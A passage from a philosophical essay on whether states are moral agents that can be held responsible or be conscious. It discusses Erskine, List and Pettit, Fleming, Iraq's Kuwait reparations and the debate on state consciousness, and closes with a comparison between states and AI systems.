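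Participants in these experiments judged chatbots, cars and robots, and often had no company to blame instead. Kneer and Markus Christen (2024) let participants blame humans as well as the machine when they asked people in the United States, Japan and Germany about an autonomous weapon that commits a war crime. Participants were quite willing to hold the weapon responsible, and they partly excused the humans involved. A survey of onlookers cannot determine whether those humans deserved the leniency, because that depends on what they could have foreseen and prevented.

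A recognition theorist may object that attributing responsibility helps to create it. But if so, the attributions that count are those of courts, ministries and insurers, because their decisions have consequences for the parties, whereas study participants who blame a robot on a seven-point scale do not make it answerable for anything.

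## What makes a state responsible for what it did

In 1991 the UN Security Council held Iraq liable for the damage caused by its invasion of Kuwait, and Iraq finished paying in January 2022. By then an American-led invasion had overthrown the government responsible, a later government had executed Saddam Hussein, who ordered the attack, and most living Iraqis had been born after 1991. Making Iraq pay makes sense only if the attack was Iraq's own act and Iraq was still the same state. Some theorists defend both assumptions by arguing that a state is a moral agent, which can weigh reasons and deserve blame. Others think a state needs only representatives who act in its name to be responsible.

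### The marks of an institutional moral agent

A call to rescue distant strangers achieves little unless somebody in particular has a duty to act on it. Toni Erskine therefore asked which bodies in world politics are moral agents in *Assigning Responsibilities to Institutional Moral Agents* (2001). On her account, which she has since refined, a formal organisation is a moral agent if it meets five conditions. It has an identity beyond the sum of its members' identities. Its decision-making structure can commit it to a policy that some or all of its members do not hold, and lets it examine its own reasons for acting. It has the means to carry out its decisions, it lasts over time, and it has a conception of itself as a unit.

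The marks separate a functioning state from a collapsed one, and both from an alliance that governments put together for a single war.

| | Norway between the world wars | Somalia in the 1990s | The coalition that freed Kuwait in 1991 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity beyond its members | Yes | In law | Hardly any |
| Decision structure | Cabinet and parliament | None for the whole country | None that could overrule a member |
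| Means of action | Ministries and armed forces | None | Hundreds of thousands of troops |
| Continuity | A promise of 1919 still bound it in 1933 | Its treaties and debts survived | It broke up after the war |
| Conception of itself as a unit | Strong | Disputed, since the north had declared independence | Weak |

Somalia still had its obligations but had no one to make decisions for it. The coalition had enormous force, but each government decided for itself what to contribute and could have taken its troops home. Command was also split between an American general, who led the Western forces, and a Saudi prince, who led the Arab ones. If a coalition aircraft hit a shelter, the country that sent the aircraft would therefore be to blame.

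Most states, multinational companies and campaigning organisations meet Erskine's criteria for moral agency, and she allows that intergovernmental organisations may meet them, at least for a time. She has since used similar criteria to describe synthetic moral agents, which are machines that would qualify. She separates moral agency from freedom to act, so a government without the influence to restrain a neighbour from attacking civilians can be a moral agent and still deserve no blame for the attack.

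Iraq in 1990 is harder to classify than Norway or Somalia. It had an identity, an army and a decision-making structure that could commit millions of people to a war they had not chosen. But it had little capacity to examine its own reasons. Nizar al-Khazraji, the army's chief of staff, later said that he learned of the invasion of Kuwait after it had begun, and ministers knew that contradicting the president could be dangerous. Erskine sets a low threshold for moral agency, because human beings are poor deliberators too, so she could count Iraq as a moral agent, though a bad one. On a stricter reading, Iraq was barely fit to be blamed, even though it paid the largest reparations of recent decades.

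### Facing a choice, judging it and controlling it

In *Group Agency*, List and Pettit set three conditions for holding a group agent responsible for a particular act. The group must face a morally significant choice, in which it could do right or wrong. It must have the understanding and evidence to judge its options. And it must have the control to choose between them.

A dog beside an unattended roast fails the condition about judgement. The security cabinet in the earlier example passes because its agenda includes a moral question, whether a breach of the treaty would justify a strike, and its voting procedure produces an answer. A group that never considered such questions might fail through neglect. List and Pettit think holding groups responsible can be worthwhile partly because it pushes them to develop the habit of considering them.

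Control is the difficult condition, since individuals perform all of a group's acts. If the pilot controls whether the bomb falls, there seems to be nothing left for the state to control. List and Pettit answer with the example of a closed flask that breaks when the water in it boils. One molecule cracks the glass, but the boiling also explains the break, because at that temperature some molecule was almost certain to do it. Similarly, if a government orders an air raid and one pilot falls ill, another flies. The order explains the raid regardless of which pilot drops the bomb. The state and the pilot can therefore both have control, and blaming the state does not excuse the pilot.

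The answer works less well for the person who gives the order. The doubt about whether another American president would have invaded Iraq also applies to Iraq's invasion of Kuwait. If nobody but Saddam Hussein would have ordered that invasion, the control we attribute to Iraq was mostly his.

List and Pettit also argue that if we blame only individuals, nobody will be to blame for some serious wrongs, a problem philosophers call a responsibility gap. They cite the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a British ferry that sailed from Zeebrugge in March 1987 with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. An official inquiry found carelessness at every level of the company. The manslaughter prosecution still collapsed in 1990, because under English law the company could be guilty only if one of its senior people was, and the judge found too little evidence against any of them.

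The gap by itself is weak evidence that the company was to blame, since some disasters may have no one guilty enough to convict. The facts of the case are better evidence. Captains had asked for warning lights on the bridge to show whether the doors were shut, and managers had dismissed the requests. The company therefore faced a choice that affected people's lives, and it had the information to judge that choice and the money to fit the lights.

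### Responsibility without a group mind

Sean Fleming's *Leviathan on a Leash* (2020) offers a theory of state responsibility that does not depend on these abilities. He takes it from Hobbes's account of representation, in which an overseer can act for a bridge. When a state's authorised representatives wage war, sign a treaty or borrow money, the act is attributable to the state, and the whole state is responsible for it. As he writes in *Introduction to Leviathan on a Leash*, this accounts for what states do without "the metaphysical baggage of corporate agency".

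Fleming describes political representation as a triangle. Subjects authorise representatives, the representatives act in the name of the state, and the state's benefits and burdens, such as protection and taxes, go to its subjects. A treaty outlasts both the government that signed it and the citizens of the day, so Fleming rejects the common view that politicians simply represent the citizens. His argument is close to Maitland's point about Nusquamia's debt.

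He drops Hobbes's view that subjects authorise the sovereign unanimously, permanently and without limit. A state whose sovereign had such authority could owe little to its subjects or to foreigners, so a theory of state responsibility would not have much to explain.

Fleming compares holding a whole state responsible to imprisonment, which would have no place in an ideally just world. He thinks the practice is worse than imprisonment in one respect, because some prisoners deserve their sentences, while young Greeks did nothing to deserve the debts that earlier governments ran up. By the standards we apply between individuals, he writes, holding a state responsible looks like "a ghastly form of guilt-by-association", but he thinks it can still be legitimate, under certain conditions, by the standards of politics.

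This theory explains Somalia's debts more easily than Erskine's marks do, because a state without a government can still owe money, just as a bridge still owes its mason after one overseer leaves and before the next is appointed. It has more trouble with blame, since nobody thinks a bridge can be guilty. On Fleming's account we can hold Iraq liable for compensation for invading Kuwait, but it is hard to see how we could condemn Iraq, as opposed to the people who ran it. I think this limitation is acceptable, since the victims mostly needed money and there were people to condemn.

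Dictators pose a more serious problem. Fleming himself asks why Iraqis should have had to pay for a war waged by a man who terrorised them. If a representative's authority comes from his subjects, few Iraqis had freely given Saddam Hussein any. If it comes simply from holding office, the subjects' side of the triangle is unnecessary.

### The legal rules of attribution

International lawyers base a state's responsibility on the office held by the person who acted. The Centre for International Law's *2001 Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) contains the articles that the International Law Commission, a body of jurists that drafts rules for the United Nations, adopted in August 2001. They are not a treaty, but courts regularly rely on them. Under the articles, a state commits a wrongful act when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international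 obligations. The definition does not mention intention or knowledge, although a particular obligation may require them, as the ban on genocide does.

As a basic rule, whatever a state's organs do counts as the state's act. An organ can be a parliament, a judge or a provincial police officer, and its rank makes no difference. The rule also covers private bodies when they use governmental powers the law has given them, as a firm does when it runs a prison.

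State responsibility even covers the acts of officials who disobey orders. In 1914 Mexican officers demanded money from Jean-Baptiste Caire, a Frenchman who kept a boarding house in Mexico City, and shot him when they did not get it. Nobody had authorised this, but in 1929 a claims commission held Mexico responsible because the men had used their position as officers. Hobbes's wool merchant, however, owed nothing when his agent exceeded his commission. The difference is reasonable, because a seller can check an agent's commission, but Caire could hardly have checked what the officers were authorised to do.

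International law normally attributes private people's conduct to a state only if they act on its instructions or under its direction or control. In 1986 the International Court of Justice applied a demanding version of this test to the Contras, the rebels whom the United States was arming, training and paying to fight the government of Nicaragua. The court held the United States responsible for supporting the rebels and for mining Nicaraguan harbours. It did not hold the United States responsible for the rebels' killings of civilians, because it found no proof that the United States had effective control of the operations in which they were killed.

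A state can also become responsible for an act after the fact by acknowledging and adopting it. When militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in November 1979, the court found that the seizure was not Iran's act, though Iran had failed in its duty to protect the building. Once Ayatollah Khomeini, Iran's leader, approved the occupation and ordered it to continue, the militants were acting for Iran.

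Under the articles, if the authorities have vanished and private people take over a task of government that someone has to do, their conduct in that role also counts as the state's. In 1987 a tribunal used this idea to hold Iran responsible for revolutionary guards who had been checking travellers at Tehran airport before the new government had properly organised itself. If rebels win, what they did during the rebellion also counts as the conduct of the state they now govern.

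Neither theory of responsibility predicts these rules well. Somalia in the 1990s had no decision structure, one of Erskine's marks, but under the rule on absent authorities a militia that ran a customs post might still have committed wrongs that counted as Somalia's. Nobody has authorised rebels when they shell a foreign consulate, so Fleming's account does not easily explain why the shelling becomes the state's act if the rebels win. The lawyers seem mainly concerned that a foreign victim should be able to claim against whoever holds governmental power, without investigating how they got it. The articles leave open the separate responsibility of the individuals who did the harm.

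### Iraq's reparations for Kuwait

When Iraqi troops invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990, their actions were easy to attribute to Iraq because an army is an organ of its state. According to the final report in the United Nations Compensation Commission's *Letter dated 10 February 2022 from the President of the Governing Council* (2022), the Security Council affirmed in 1991 that Iraq was liable for any direct loss, including environmental damage, and Iraq expressly accepted this. The Commission therefore never tried Iraq. Its panels assessed whether a loss was a direct result of the invasion, whether the claimant had suffered it, and how much it was worth.

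Governments and international organisations submitted about 2.7 million claims, mostly on behalf of their nationals, for a total of 352 billion dollars. The Commission awarded 52.4 billion, about 15 per cent of that, to roughly 1.5 million claimants. It paid individuals first, with a fixed 2,500 dollars for a person who had to flee Iraq or Kuwait and 5,000 for a family. Individuals made up 99.7 per cent of successful claimants, but about 41 billion dollars went to companies, governments and international organisations. The Daily Tribune's *Iraq pays last chunk of $52.4 billion Gulf War reparations* reports that the largest award, 14.7 billion dollars, went to Kuwait's state oil company for damage after retreating troops set fire to its wells.

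The money came from Iraq's oil exports. The Security Council first set the share at 30 per cent of the proceeds, then cut it to 25 per cent in 2000 to leave more for Iraqis' humanitarian needs. In May 2003, weeks after the fall of Saddam Hussein, it cut the share to 5 per cent, but provided that the duty to pay would normally bind any recognised government of Iraq "and any successor thereto". From the end of 2014, while Iraq was fighting the Islamic State group, the Commission let it postpone payment. Deposits resumed in 2018 at 0.5 per cent, rose to 1.5 per cent in 2019 and reached 3 per cent in 2020. The last payment, of 629,324,488 dollars, was made on 13 January 2022. By then the Commission had decided not to award interest, largely because there was no money for it.

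Iraq had between 17 and 18 million people in 1990, so the total came to about 3,000 dollars per person, more than the Commission gave someone who had fled the invasion. The Security Council's concern for humanitarian needs in 2000 suggests it knew that the Iraqi people were the ones paying.

### Passing the bill to citizens

Erskine holds that a state is a moral agent but not a moral patient, meaning that nobody owes it anything for its own sake. Its inhabitants are moral patients, and any penalty imposed on the state affects them. In *Responsibility for States' Actions*, Collins and Lawford-Smith therefore ask whether the state is a collective agent, what it is composed of, and who is responsible for its actions if citizens are not.

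Lawford-Smith argues in *Not in their name* that ordinary citizens are not to blame for what their state does, because they do not meet the conditions for being members of the group agent that acts. She blames the people who work in public services instead. Her account defines who belongs to the state more clearly than List and Pettit's does, but it oddly blames a pensions clerk and excuses a newspaper owner who campaigned for the war. Public employees also could not raise 52 billion dollars among themselves to pay the bill.

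*Who should pay for a state's wrongdoings?* (Pasternak 2021) defends passing costs on to citizens, but only in some countries. Pasternak thinks citizens can share responsibility for repairing a wrong without sharing the blame for it. People who act together intend to do their part in something, and those who keep taking part after losing an argument about one decision still belong to the "we" that carried it out. Citizens of a democracy do their part by paying taxes, obeying the law and voting. Few of them chose their state, but most of us think families create obligations even though few people chose theirs. Pasternak answers Lawford-Smith by treating only the core institutions as the group agent, with citizens taking part more peripherally.

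According to Collins's review, *Avia Pasternak, Responsible Citizens, Irresponsible States*, Pasternak thinks participation counts only if it is genuine. A citizen must take part knowingly, and must either be able to refuse without an unreasonable burden or be someone who would carry on even if she could. Pasternak compares such citizens to the owner of a tiger, who is strictly liable in law if it escapes, however carefully he locked the cage. Both have accepted a gamble for its benefits. As evidence that most citizens of democracies qualify, she cites Eurobarometer surveys in which at least 80 per cent of respondents in every country reported some attachment to it.

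Iraqis under Saddam Hussein served in the army, attended rallies and informed on dissidents, but Pasternak thinks repression and propaganda make it wrong to treat this participation as willing. She concludes that compensation schemes unjustly burden the citizens of such states and that the international community should pursue the guilty instead. But the Egyptian and Indian workers who fled Kuwait in 1990 were as innocent as the Iraqis, and the assets of Saddam Hussein's circle would probably not have covered everyone's losses. Some blameless people would have had to bear the rest, and Pasternak would have to accept that these might be the workers.

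The comparison with strict liability also fits badly with another part of her theory. *Citizenship as strict liability*, a 2022 review essay on the book, points out that Pasternak excuses citizens when officials act outside their authority. If a corrupt regulator licensed oil drilling despite knowing it was dangerous, and the oil reached another country's coast, citizens would owe nothing under Pasternak's theory. But under strict liability, the keeper of a tiger pays even when someone else was at fault for its escape. The law of state responsibility would also attribute the licence to the state.

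Collins doubts that acting together is a gamble, since people usually join forces to gain control over results they could not achieve alone. She also doubts the surveys, because people may feel attached to their country as a fate they have to accept. Where a state has oppressed a minority, as Australia has oppressed its Indigenous people, some members of that minority may not be willing participants even on Pasternak's own test. A Belarusian-language review, *Pasternak, A. Responsible Citizens, Irresponsible States* (2026), presents Pasternak's book as a contribution to a heated public argument in Eastern Europe about how far a population is responsible for its state.

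Collins (2016) had earlier proposed her own method in *Distributing States' Duties*, arguing that the costs of a group's duty should be divided according to what gave rise to the duty. She imagines five teenagers who move furniture for pocket money. Tim is chatting and loses his grip on a bookcase, which breaks a child's foot. If the group's duty to pay comes only from the wrong, and only Tim was careless, Tim should pay all of it. If the duty also comes from the group's ability to help, and the wrong counts for twice as much, two thirds of the bill should be divided by wrongdoing and one third by ability to pay. If the bill were $900 and the five had equal means, Tim would owe $660 and the others $60 each.

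This is harder for states because the wrongdoers may be dead, leaving a share that nobody alive deserves to bear. Collins calls this a shortfall. She thinks it matters only if the state has other reasons to act, and that those reasons then show who should bear it. For example, living members may have benefited from the wrong, have a special relationship with the victims, or be unusually able to help.

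Under her method, the people who planned and ran the invasion of Kuwait would pay first, as far as anyone could reach their money. Hardly any other Iraqis had benefited from it, so the case for charging them would depend on their ability to pay and the relationship that comes from belonging to the state that did the wrong. Iraq's ability to pay was limited after sanctions, another invasion and a civil war. She could therefore probably justify some Iraqi payments after 2003, but a smaller sum than the Commission collected, with more of it coming from the rich.

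The actual distribution was probably close to the reverse. Collins observes that when a state raises the money by cutting public services, the people who depend on those services lose most. In Iraq, that meant families who relied on government food rations, which the state paid for with oil.

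## Whether a state could be conscious

When Iraq paid for invading Kuwait, Iraqi families suffered, but hardly anyone asked whether Iraq itself did too. A state can suffer only if it has phenomenal consciousness, or subjective experience. In the philosopher Thomas Nagel's phrase, there must be something it is like to be that state, as there is for a bat and presumably is not for a chair. Wendt took up the question of state consciousness in 2004 because he held that a person in the full sense must be both conscious and an organism.

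### Organism and superorganism

States fit the description of an organism fairly well. They have boundaries, divide labour among specialised parts, repair damage and keep some internal conditions steady, as a central bank tries to do with prices. Because their parts are people, who are themselves organisms, Wendt calls the state a superorganism, a word biologists use for a group of creatures organised like a single organism. A honeybee colony, a standard example, keeps its brood nest at about 35°C because bees fan their wings when they are hot and shiver when they are cold, although no bee knows the temperature of the whole nest.

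The comparison between a state and a bee colony is weakest on reproduction. A worker bee seldom has offspring, so her genes survive mainly through the colony, which helps explain why she will die defending it. Citizens have their own children, can emigrate, and sometimes desert. A biologist could reasonably call a state a loose superorganism or decline to. The choice matters little to whether a state is conscious, since an oak is also an organism and few people think it feels anything.

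Wendt's defence of state intentions does not extend to consciousness. He can define an intention by what it does, but nobody has a comparable definition of pain. We can describe everything pain makes people do and still wonder why it hurts. Physicalists have not explained how a brain produces experience, so Wendt thought they had no theory to extend to something without a brain. A defender of state consciousness would have to give up physicalism.

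Wendt turned to quantum theory in *Quantum Mind and Social Science* (2015). He proposed that experience is a basic feature of matter and that human beings are in effect walking wave functions. A wave function is the mathematical description of a quantum system's possible states. People would then be less separate from one another than classical physics implies, which leaves open the possibility of experience at the level of a group. Many physicists doubt that quantum states could survive for long in warm, wet tissue. Max Tegmark calculated in 2000 that in the brain they would last at most about a ten-trillionth of a second, whereas neural processes take at least a thousandth of a second. Even if he was wrong about brains, Wendt would need a further argument to extend the claim from one brain to a country.

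### Rabbits, aliens and the United States

The American philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel drew the opposite conclusion about physicalism, which he calls materialism, in his 2015 paper *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious*. Kramer sets out the steps of the argument in *What it might be like to be a group agent*.

Materialists generally think that rabbits are conscious, so they cannot believe that consciousness requires a human brain. They would probably also attribute consciousness to aliens who had evolved separately and behaved much as we do, even if the aliens had no neurons. Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Are Weird Aliens Conscious?*, reports that most scientists and philosophers of mind accept some version of the view that other materials, such as silicon chips, could support consciousness. He also thinks that two of the three arguments he considers for this view fail,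 so it is less well defended than its popularity suggests. A materialist who accepts it must hold that a brain is conscious and chicken soup is not because of how their matter is organised.

Schwitzgebel then imagines squid-like aliens that think partly with their limbs. They can detach a limb and keep thinking, because the limb exchanges signals with the rest of the body as fast as before. If such a creature stays conscious, a conscious being can have gaps between its parts. Another species he imagines looks like a woolly mammoth but has a head full of ants, which function as its neurons.

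The United States is made up of scattered people who exchange enormous amounts of information. The country monitors itself, pursues goals and responds to threats in sophisticated ways. Schwitzgebel argues that, by the standards that count rabbits and aliens as conscious, it probably has "a stream of conscious experience over and above the experiences of its members".

Schwitzgebel and Wendt disagree because Wendt asks how matter could produce experience at all and finds no answer, while Schwitzgebel assumes that it does so in us by being organised in a certain way, and looks for other things organised in that way. A reader who finds Schwitzgebel's conclusion absurd can therefore take his argument as a case against materialism. The philosopher Ned Block used a similar idea for that purpose in 1978. He imagined the people of China linked by radio so that together they copied the workings of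 one brain. He doubted that this would create a new mind, and concluded that the right organisation might not be enough to produce one.

The argument is weakest where it moves from the aliens to the United States. We would be confident that the aliens were conscious largely because they could talk to us, and in Kramer's version they even report a single stream of experience. But a press officer with a mind of her own writes sentences like "the United States is deeply saddened", and nobody would conclude that the country felt differently if she chose a different adverb.

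### Measuring integration

List (2015), in *What is it like to be a group agent?*, replied that groups such as states have either no experience or almost none. He distinguishes experience from awareness, which means having information and being able to use and report it. On his account, groups can literally have awareness. The FBI can be aware of a suspect, and a company can turn its attention to a scandal. List even finds something like sleep in his university, which closes its offices for the vacation and responds only in an emergency, though this doesn't imply that the university feels anything.

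To decide whether groups have experience, List needs a principle linking experience to something we can observe. If every goal-directed system had experience, groups would have it, but so would thermostats. If experience required thoughts about one's own thoughts, a well-organised committee might have it and a dog might not. If it required a living brain, groups would not have it, but we still wouldn't know what is special about brains. The psychologist Bernard Baars tied consciousness to a "global workspace" that passes information between the specialised parts of a system. A cabinet office could be such a workspace, but List doubts that passing information around explains why anyone experiences that information.

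List settles on the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory. Tononi holds that a system is conscious to the degree that its parts depend on one another, which he measures by a quantity called Φ (phi). List uses a simplified definition of Φ by Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who rejects the theory.

Take a set of switches, each on or off, and a rule that determines their next state from their present one. Divide the switches into two groups, A and B. Hold A's present state fixed, set B's switches at random, and see how uncertain A's next state becomes. This uncertainty, averaged over A's possible present states, is

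EI(B→A) = H(Y_A | X_A)

where X_A is A's present state, Y_A is its next state, and H is entropy in bits. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. EI(A→B) measures the dependence in the other direction. We try every way of dividing the switches and choose the one for which the sum of the two quantities, divided by the number of switches in the smaller group, is lowest. Φ is that sum before the division:

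Φ = EI(A→B) + EI(B→A)

If each switch flips at every step, no switch affects another and Φ is zero. Suppose instead that four switches form a ring and each copies its left-hand neighbour. If we cut the ring into two adjacent pairs, one switch in each pair copies a switch in the other, so each direction contributes one bit and Φ is two. A ring of a thousand switches also has a Φ of two, because we can still halve it by cutting in two places. Size alone therefore does not make a system integrated, and a country of 340 million people could have a low Φ.

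Some evidence suggests that Φ is related to consciousness. The cerebellum has more neurons than the cerebral cortex but does not seem to produce experience. Tononi thinks this is because the cortex has far more feedback between its parts. Researchers have also stimulated the cortex with magnetic pulses. In awake people, the pulses trigger a complex pattern of activity that spreads widely, but when consciousness fades, the response stays local or becomes uniform.

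List gives three reasons for thinking that Φ is low in a state or a company. One is that most interaction in large organisations happens within units rather than between them. Suppose a government consists of two equally large ministries that send each other a single yes-or-no message at each step. Setting one ministry's state at random then adds at most one bit of uncertainty to the other, whatever goes on inside them, so the government's Φ cannot exceed two bits.

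He also thinks that a central body, such as a board of directors, would mostly keep working if part of it behaved at random. If one of nine directors votes by tossing a coin, and the others are each as likely to vote yes as no, the coin decides the result only when the other eight split evenly, which happens about 27 per cent of the time. But Φ depends on dividing the board more evenly than one against eight. If four directors toss coins and the other five split three to two, the side with two wins five times in sixteen, so the board looks much less robust.

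List's remaining reason is that most of a group's information processing takes place inside its members' heads. This is true, but Φ measures the dependence between parts in bits, not as a share of total processing. Most of what Americans think goes unsaid, but they still tell one another a great deal. No one has calculated Φ for a mouse's brain or the United States, and Aaronson conjectures that the calculation is intractable for large systems. List's claim that a group would score far below a mouse is a reasonable guess about how organisations work, and the ministries show why it might be right.

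Tononi excludes group consciousness more directly, with a rule he calls the exclusion postulate. Under this rule, when one integrated system lies inside another, only the one with the highest Φ is conscious. The United States would therefore not be conscious, because its citizens' brains presumably each integrate more information than the country does. The philosopher Hilary Putnam had earlier stipulated a similar rule for pain, partly to avoid concluding that a swarm of bees could feel it as one creature.

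Kramer objects that such rules assume what they are meant to prove and have odd results. Tononi accepts that a camera has a tiny amount of consciousness, but under his rule the camera would lose that consciousness when an engineer built it into a conscious robot. Similarly, the rule implies that if a country ever integrated more information than its citizens' brains, the citizens would all stop having experiences even though nothing had changed inside their skulls. Kramer concludes that groups could in principle be conscious, but that their experience would probably be very unlike ours. Anyone who believes in group consciousness must also explain how separate experiences could combine into one.

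List's argument depends on integrated information theory. Aaronson described a machine that would only perform a mechanical calculation and would have an enormous Φ, although it would hardly be conscious. List can accept this because his argument requires a high Φ to be necessary for consciousness, not sufficient. In 2023 more than a hundred researchers signed a letter calling the theory pseudoscience, and in 2025 a consortium that had tested it alongside a version of Baars's theory on 256 people reported results that challenged both. If integrated information theory is wrong, List will need another reason to deny that states have experiences, though that would not give Schwitzgebel a reason to affirm that they do.

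### Lerner's anxious states

Adam Lerner brought this debate into international relations with *What's it like to be a state?*, published online in January 2020 and in print in 2021. He accepts that we may not yet be able to know whether a state has a stream of experience that its inhabitants cannot detect. He argues for a "pragmatic" notion of state consciousness that scholars with different philosophical views can use.

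Lerner starts from nine aspects of consciousness listed by the philosopher David Chalmers, which include experience itself, being awake, introspection, the ability to report one's mental states, self-consciousness, attention and voluntary control. He finds a counterpart for each in states. He concludes that anyone who accepts these as the criteria for human consciousness should accept them for states too, and that refusing is "neurochauvinism", a prejudice in favour of neurons.

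List would agree about most of these, because they are forms of the awareness that he grants to the FBI and his university. The dispute is about experience. As evidence, Lerner points to what seem to be real responses by states to felt qualities, which we cannot reduce to the responses of individuals. He cites, among other work, studies of how Americans reacted to the attacks of 11 September 2001. Roxane Cohen Silver and colleagues found that two months later, 17 per cent of Americans outside New York City reported symptoms of post-traumatic stress related to the attacks. Garrick Blalock and colleagues estimated that road deaths rose by 327 a month in late 2001 because travellers chose to drive instead of fly.

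These studies show that fear can spread to people who were nowhere near the danger. It is much less clear that they show the United States itself was afraid. Each driver who avoided flying felt her own fear, although she caught it from other people and from television. People watching a horror film also catch fear from the screen and from each other, but that doesn't give the audience a fear of its own. People often use "collective consciousness" to mean feelings that members of a group share, or their sense of being one people, and we can accept both without supposing that the group itself feels anything.

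Lerner applies his model to the study of ontological security, a term from the psychiatrist R. D. Laing and the sociologist Anthony Giddens for a person's stable sense of who they are. In the 2000s, Jennifer Mitzen and Brent Steele extended it to states. Mitzen suggested that a state can become attached even to a dangerous rivalry, because its routines with the rival sustain its identity. Critics objected that only individuals have psychological needs. Lerner replies that if states are conscious, insecurity about identity could arise at the level of the state, and scholars would not have to trace it back to anxious citizens. He compares international politics to a middle-school dance, where anxious and awkward teenagers hesitate to leave their friends.

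### The 2022 symposium

In February 2022, *Are States Conscious?* introduced a week of responses to Lerner on Duck of Minerva. Patrick Jackson, who had argued against Wendt that practices make persons, objected there that nobody can check for these nine aspects without first assuming an actor. To call a movement voluntary, for example, we must already suppose that something decided to make it. He draws on the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, who thought that we normally see that a person is in pain, rather than inferring it from a grimace, because we already take ourselves to be dealing with a human being. Jackson therefore considers consciousness a moral question about which beings we count as like us. People worry about cruelty to animals but not to toasters, and in his view no evidence could prove them right or wrong.

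Jackson overstates his point about evidence, because evidence can change people's minds about whether someone is conscious. In 2006 Adrian Owen and colleagues scanned a woman diagnosed as being in a vegetative state. When they asked her to imagine playing tennis, her brain responded much as healthy volunteers' brains did, and many people who had believed she was unaware concluded that she was conscious. But the scans could change their minds only because they already knew what such scans look like in conscious people. We have no settled case of a conscious state to compare other states with, so Jackson's objection is stronger against Lerner than it is in general.

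Jackson also asks whether a conscious state would act differently from one that was not conscious. The question is difficult for Lerner's model, because a state could follow the routines that Mitzen describes without feeling anxious. Lerner also cannot easily use Wendt's argument from successful prediction, because attributing feelings as well as intentions to a state does not obviously improve the predictions.

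Simon Frankel Pratt, in Duck of Minerva's *Awkward States* (2022), thinks Lerner confuses a claim about language with a claim about what exists. Even if we cannot translate "the nation mourned" into statements about particular people, it does not follow that there was a mourner besides those people. Pratt also thinks the table matching features of consciousness to features of states stretches words such as "introspection" and persuades only readers who already believe that states can have minds. His main complaint is that the conclusion makes no difference to research, because scholars who treat states as anxious will keep doing so and most of their critics object for other reasons.

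Brent Steele admired the article but agreed that the problem did not need solving. In *State Consciousness and Ontological Security* (Duck of Minerva, 2022), he recalls that the field grew quickly once its members mostly stopped debating whether states can have psychological needs and turned to conflicts over identity within and between societies. He also suspects that Lerner has replaced one metaphor with another, since a school dance is hardly less metaphorical than an insecure state.

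Lerner's reply on Duck of Minerva concedes more than his critics had asked for. He writes that he does not prefer Schwitzgebel's materialist answer and instead favours an "as if" conscious state, a view he connects with Ringmar and the Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen. On this view, people speak of states as though they were conscious and act accordingly, and scholars should study the consequences. He had wanted to show what scholars with materialist assumptions might be committed to. On this reading, his article gives materialists a reason to reconsider their assumptions. It gives other readers a new version of the as-if view, which adds feelings to the beliefs and interests that Gilpin and Waltz were content to pretend states had.

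### Whether a state can be wronged

If a state has experiences, it might be a moral patient. Erskine denies that it is one, and so did List and Pettit in *Group Agency*, where they held that an oil company can be responsible for a spill without having the rights of a human being, and that any rights we give to groups must serve individuals. Critics asked how this could be fair if groups and people are agents in the same sense. List answers that only a being capable of experience can matter for its own sake. He applies this to *Citizens United*, the 2010 US Supreme Court decision that extended free-speech rights in election campaigns to corporations. List sees no reason to grant such a right if it does not benefit individuals.

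On his view, a state's right to its territory is also a means of protecting people. Before Czechoslovakia ended on the last day of 1992, its politicians argued about how to divide the army's equipment and the national airline, but they did not ask what the end would be like for Czechoslovakia. If List is right, they left nobody out, but if Czechoslovakia had been conscious, they might have been arranging a death. Even then, it would be hard to say how much that should have counted against the wishes of 15 million people.

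Alexandria Innes fears that calling states conscious will give them standing at the expense of human beings. In *Someone needs to stop these violent psychopaths!* (Duck of Minerva, 2022), she points out that states do not bleed. They kill and torture people, often in the name of their own security, and phrases such as "use of force" hide the victims. She thinks that if states were conscious, that would be the best argument for abolishing them. Lerner welcomed the challenge and noted that early crowd psychologists, especially Gustave Le Bon, saw group minds as irrational and violent, partly out of contempt for ordinary people. He suggested that this history may have lowered scholars' expectations of states.

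He also concludes that consciousness cannot justify the special moral standing of human beings, since states may turn out to have it too. This damages List's argument less than it might seem to, because List does not need human beings to be unique. He thinks that other animals also have experiences and may matter for their own sake. His argument requires only that groups lack experience, a claim that depends on an unproven theory.

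Scholars of world politics have not settled whether a state could be conscious. The British International Studies Association (BISA) scheduled two panels on state personhood for its June 2026 conference, one of them on the concept's uses and limits in critical security studies. The abstract for the other, BISA's *The state, personified* (2026), reports no findings, but it notes that descriptions of states as "affective, phenomenological persons" are still controversial and links the debate to how we hold states accountable.

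Some philosophers think that accountability requires experience. According to Kramer, Matthew Baddorf argues that a group without consciousness has no mind, and that something without a mind cannot be accountable. Kramer is willing to grant this, which gives him a reason to hope that groups are conscious. Deborah Tollefsen and Erskine deny that agency requires experience. Erskine distinguishes human, institutional and synthetic moral agents, and does not include feeling among the features that make an institution a moral agent.

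Baddorf's side can appeal to remorse, since we expect a wrongdoer to feel guilty, and an apology from someone who feels nothing seems hollow. But states have apologised in ways that did not depend on anyone feeling guilty. In 1952 West Germany agreed to pay Israel three billion marks because of the Nazi persecution of the Jews. In December 1970 its chancellor, Willy Brandt, knelt at the memorial to the Warsaw ghetto. Brandt had fled the Nazis in 1933 and had no crime of his own to regret. Whatever he felt, people took the gesture as West Germany's, and they could do so without believing that West Germany felt anything.

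## How far the case for corporate agents carries over to AI systems

West Germany could apologise whether or not it felt anything, so a lack of feeling alone does not exclude something from public life. By that reasoning, a machine might also count as an actor. David Runciman, who read Hobbes's state as a person by fiction, has taken the comparison between states and machines furthest for general readers. *The Handover* (2023) argues that a few hundred years ago people began building robots called states and corporations, which can do far more than any individual and need never die. He thinks something like the "singularity", Silicon Valley's word for the day when machines that decide for themselves overrun us, has already happened.

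The Kirkus review of *The Handover* quotes David Runciman's view that states and corporations are "both like and unlike AIs". For example, a tax office and a credit-scoring program both process more cases than anyone could read, and both assess people using only the information in those cases. One difference is lifespan. The English East India Company lasted from 1600 to 1874, whereas OpenAI withdrew GPT-4 from ChatGPT in April 2025, about two years after releasing it.

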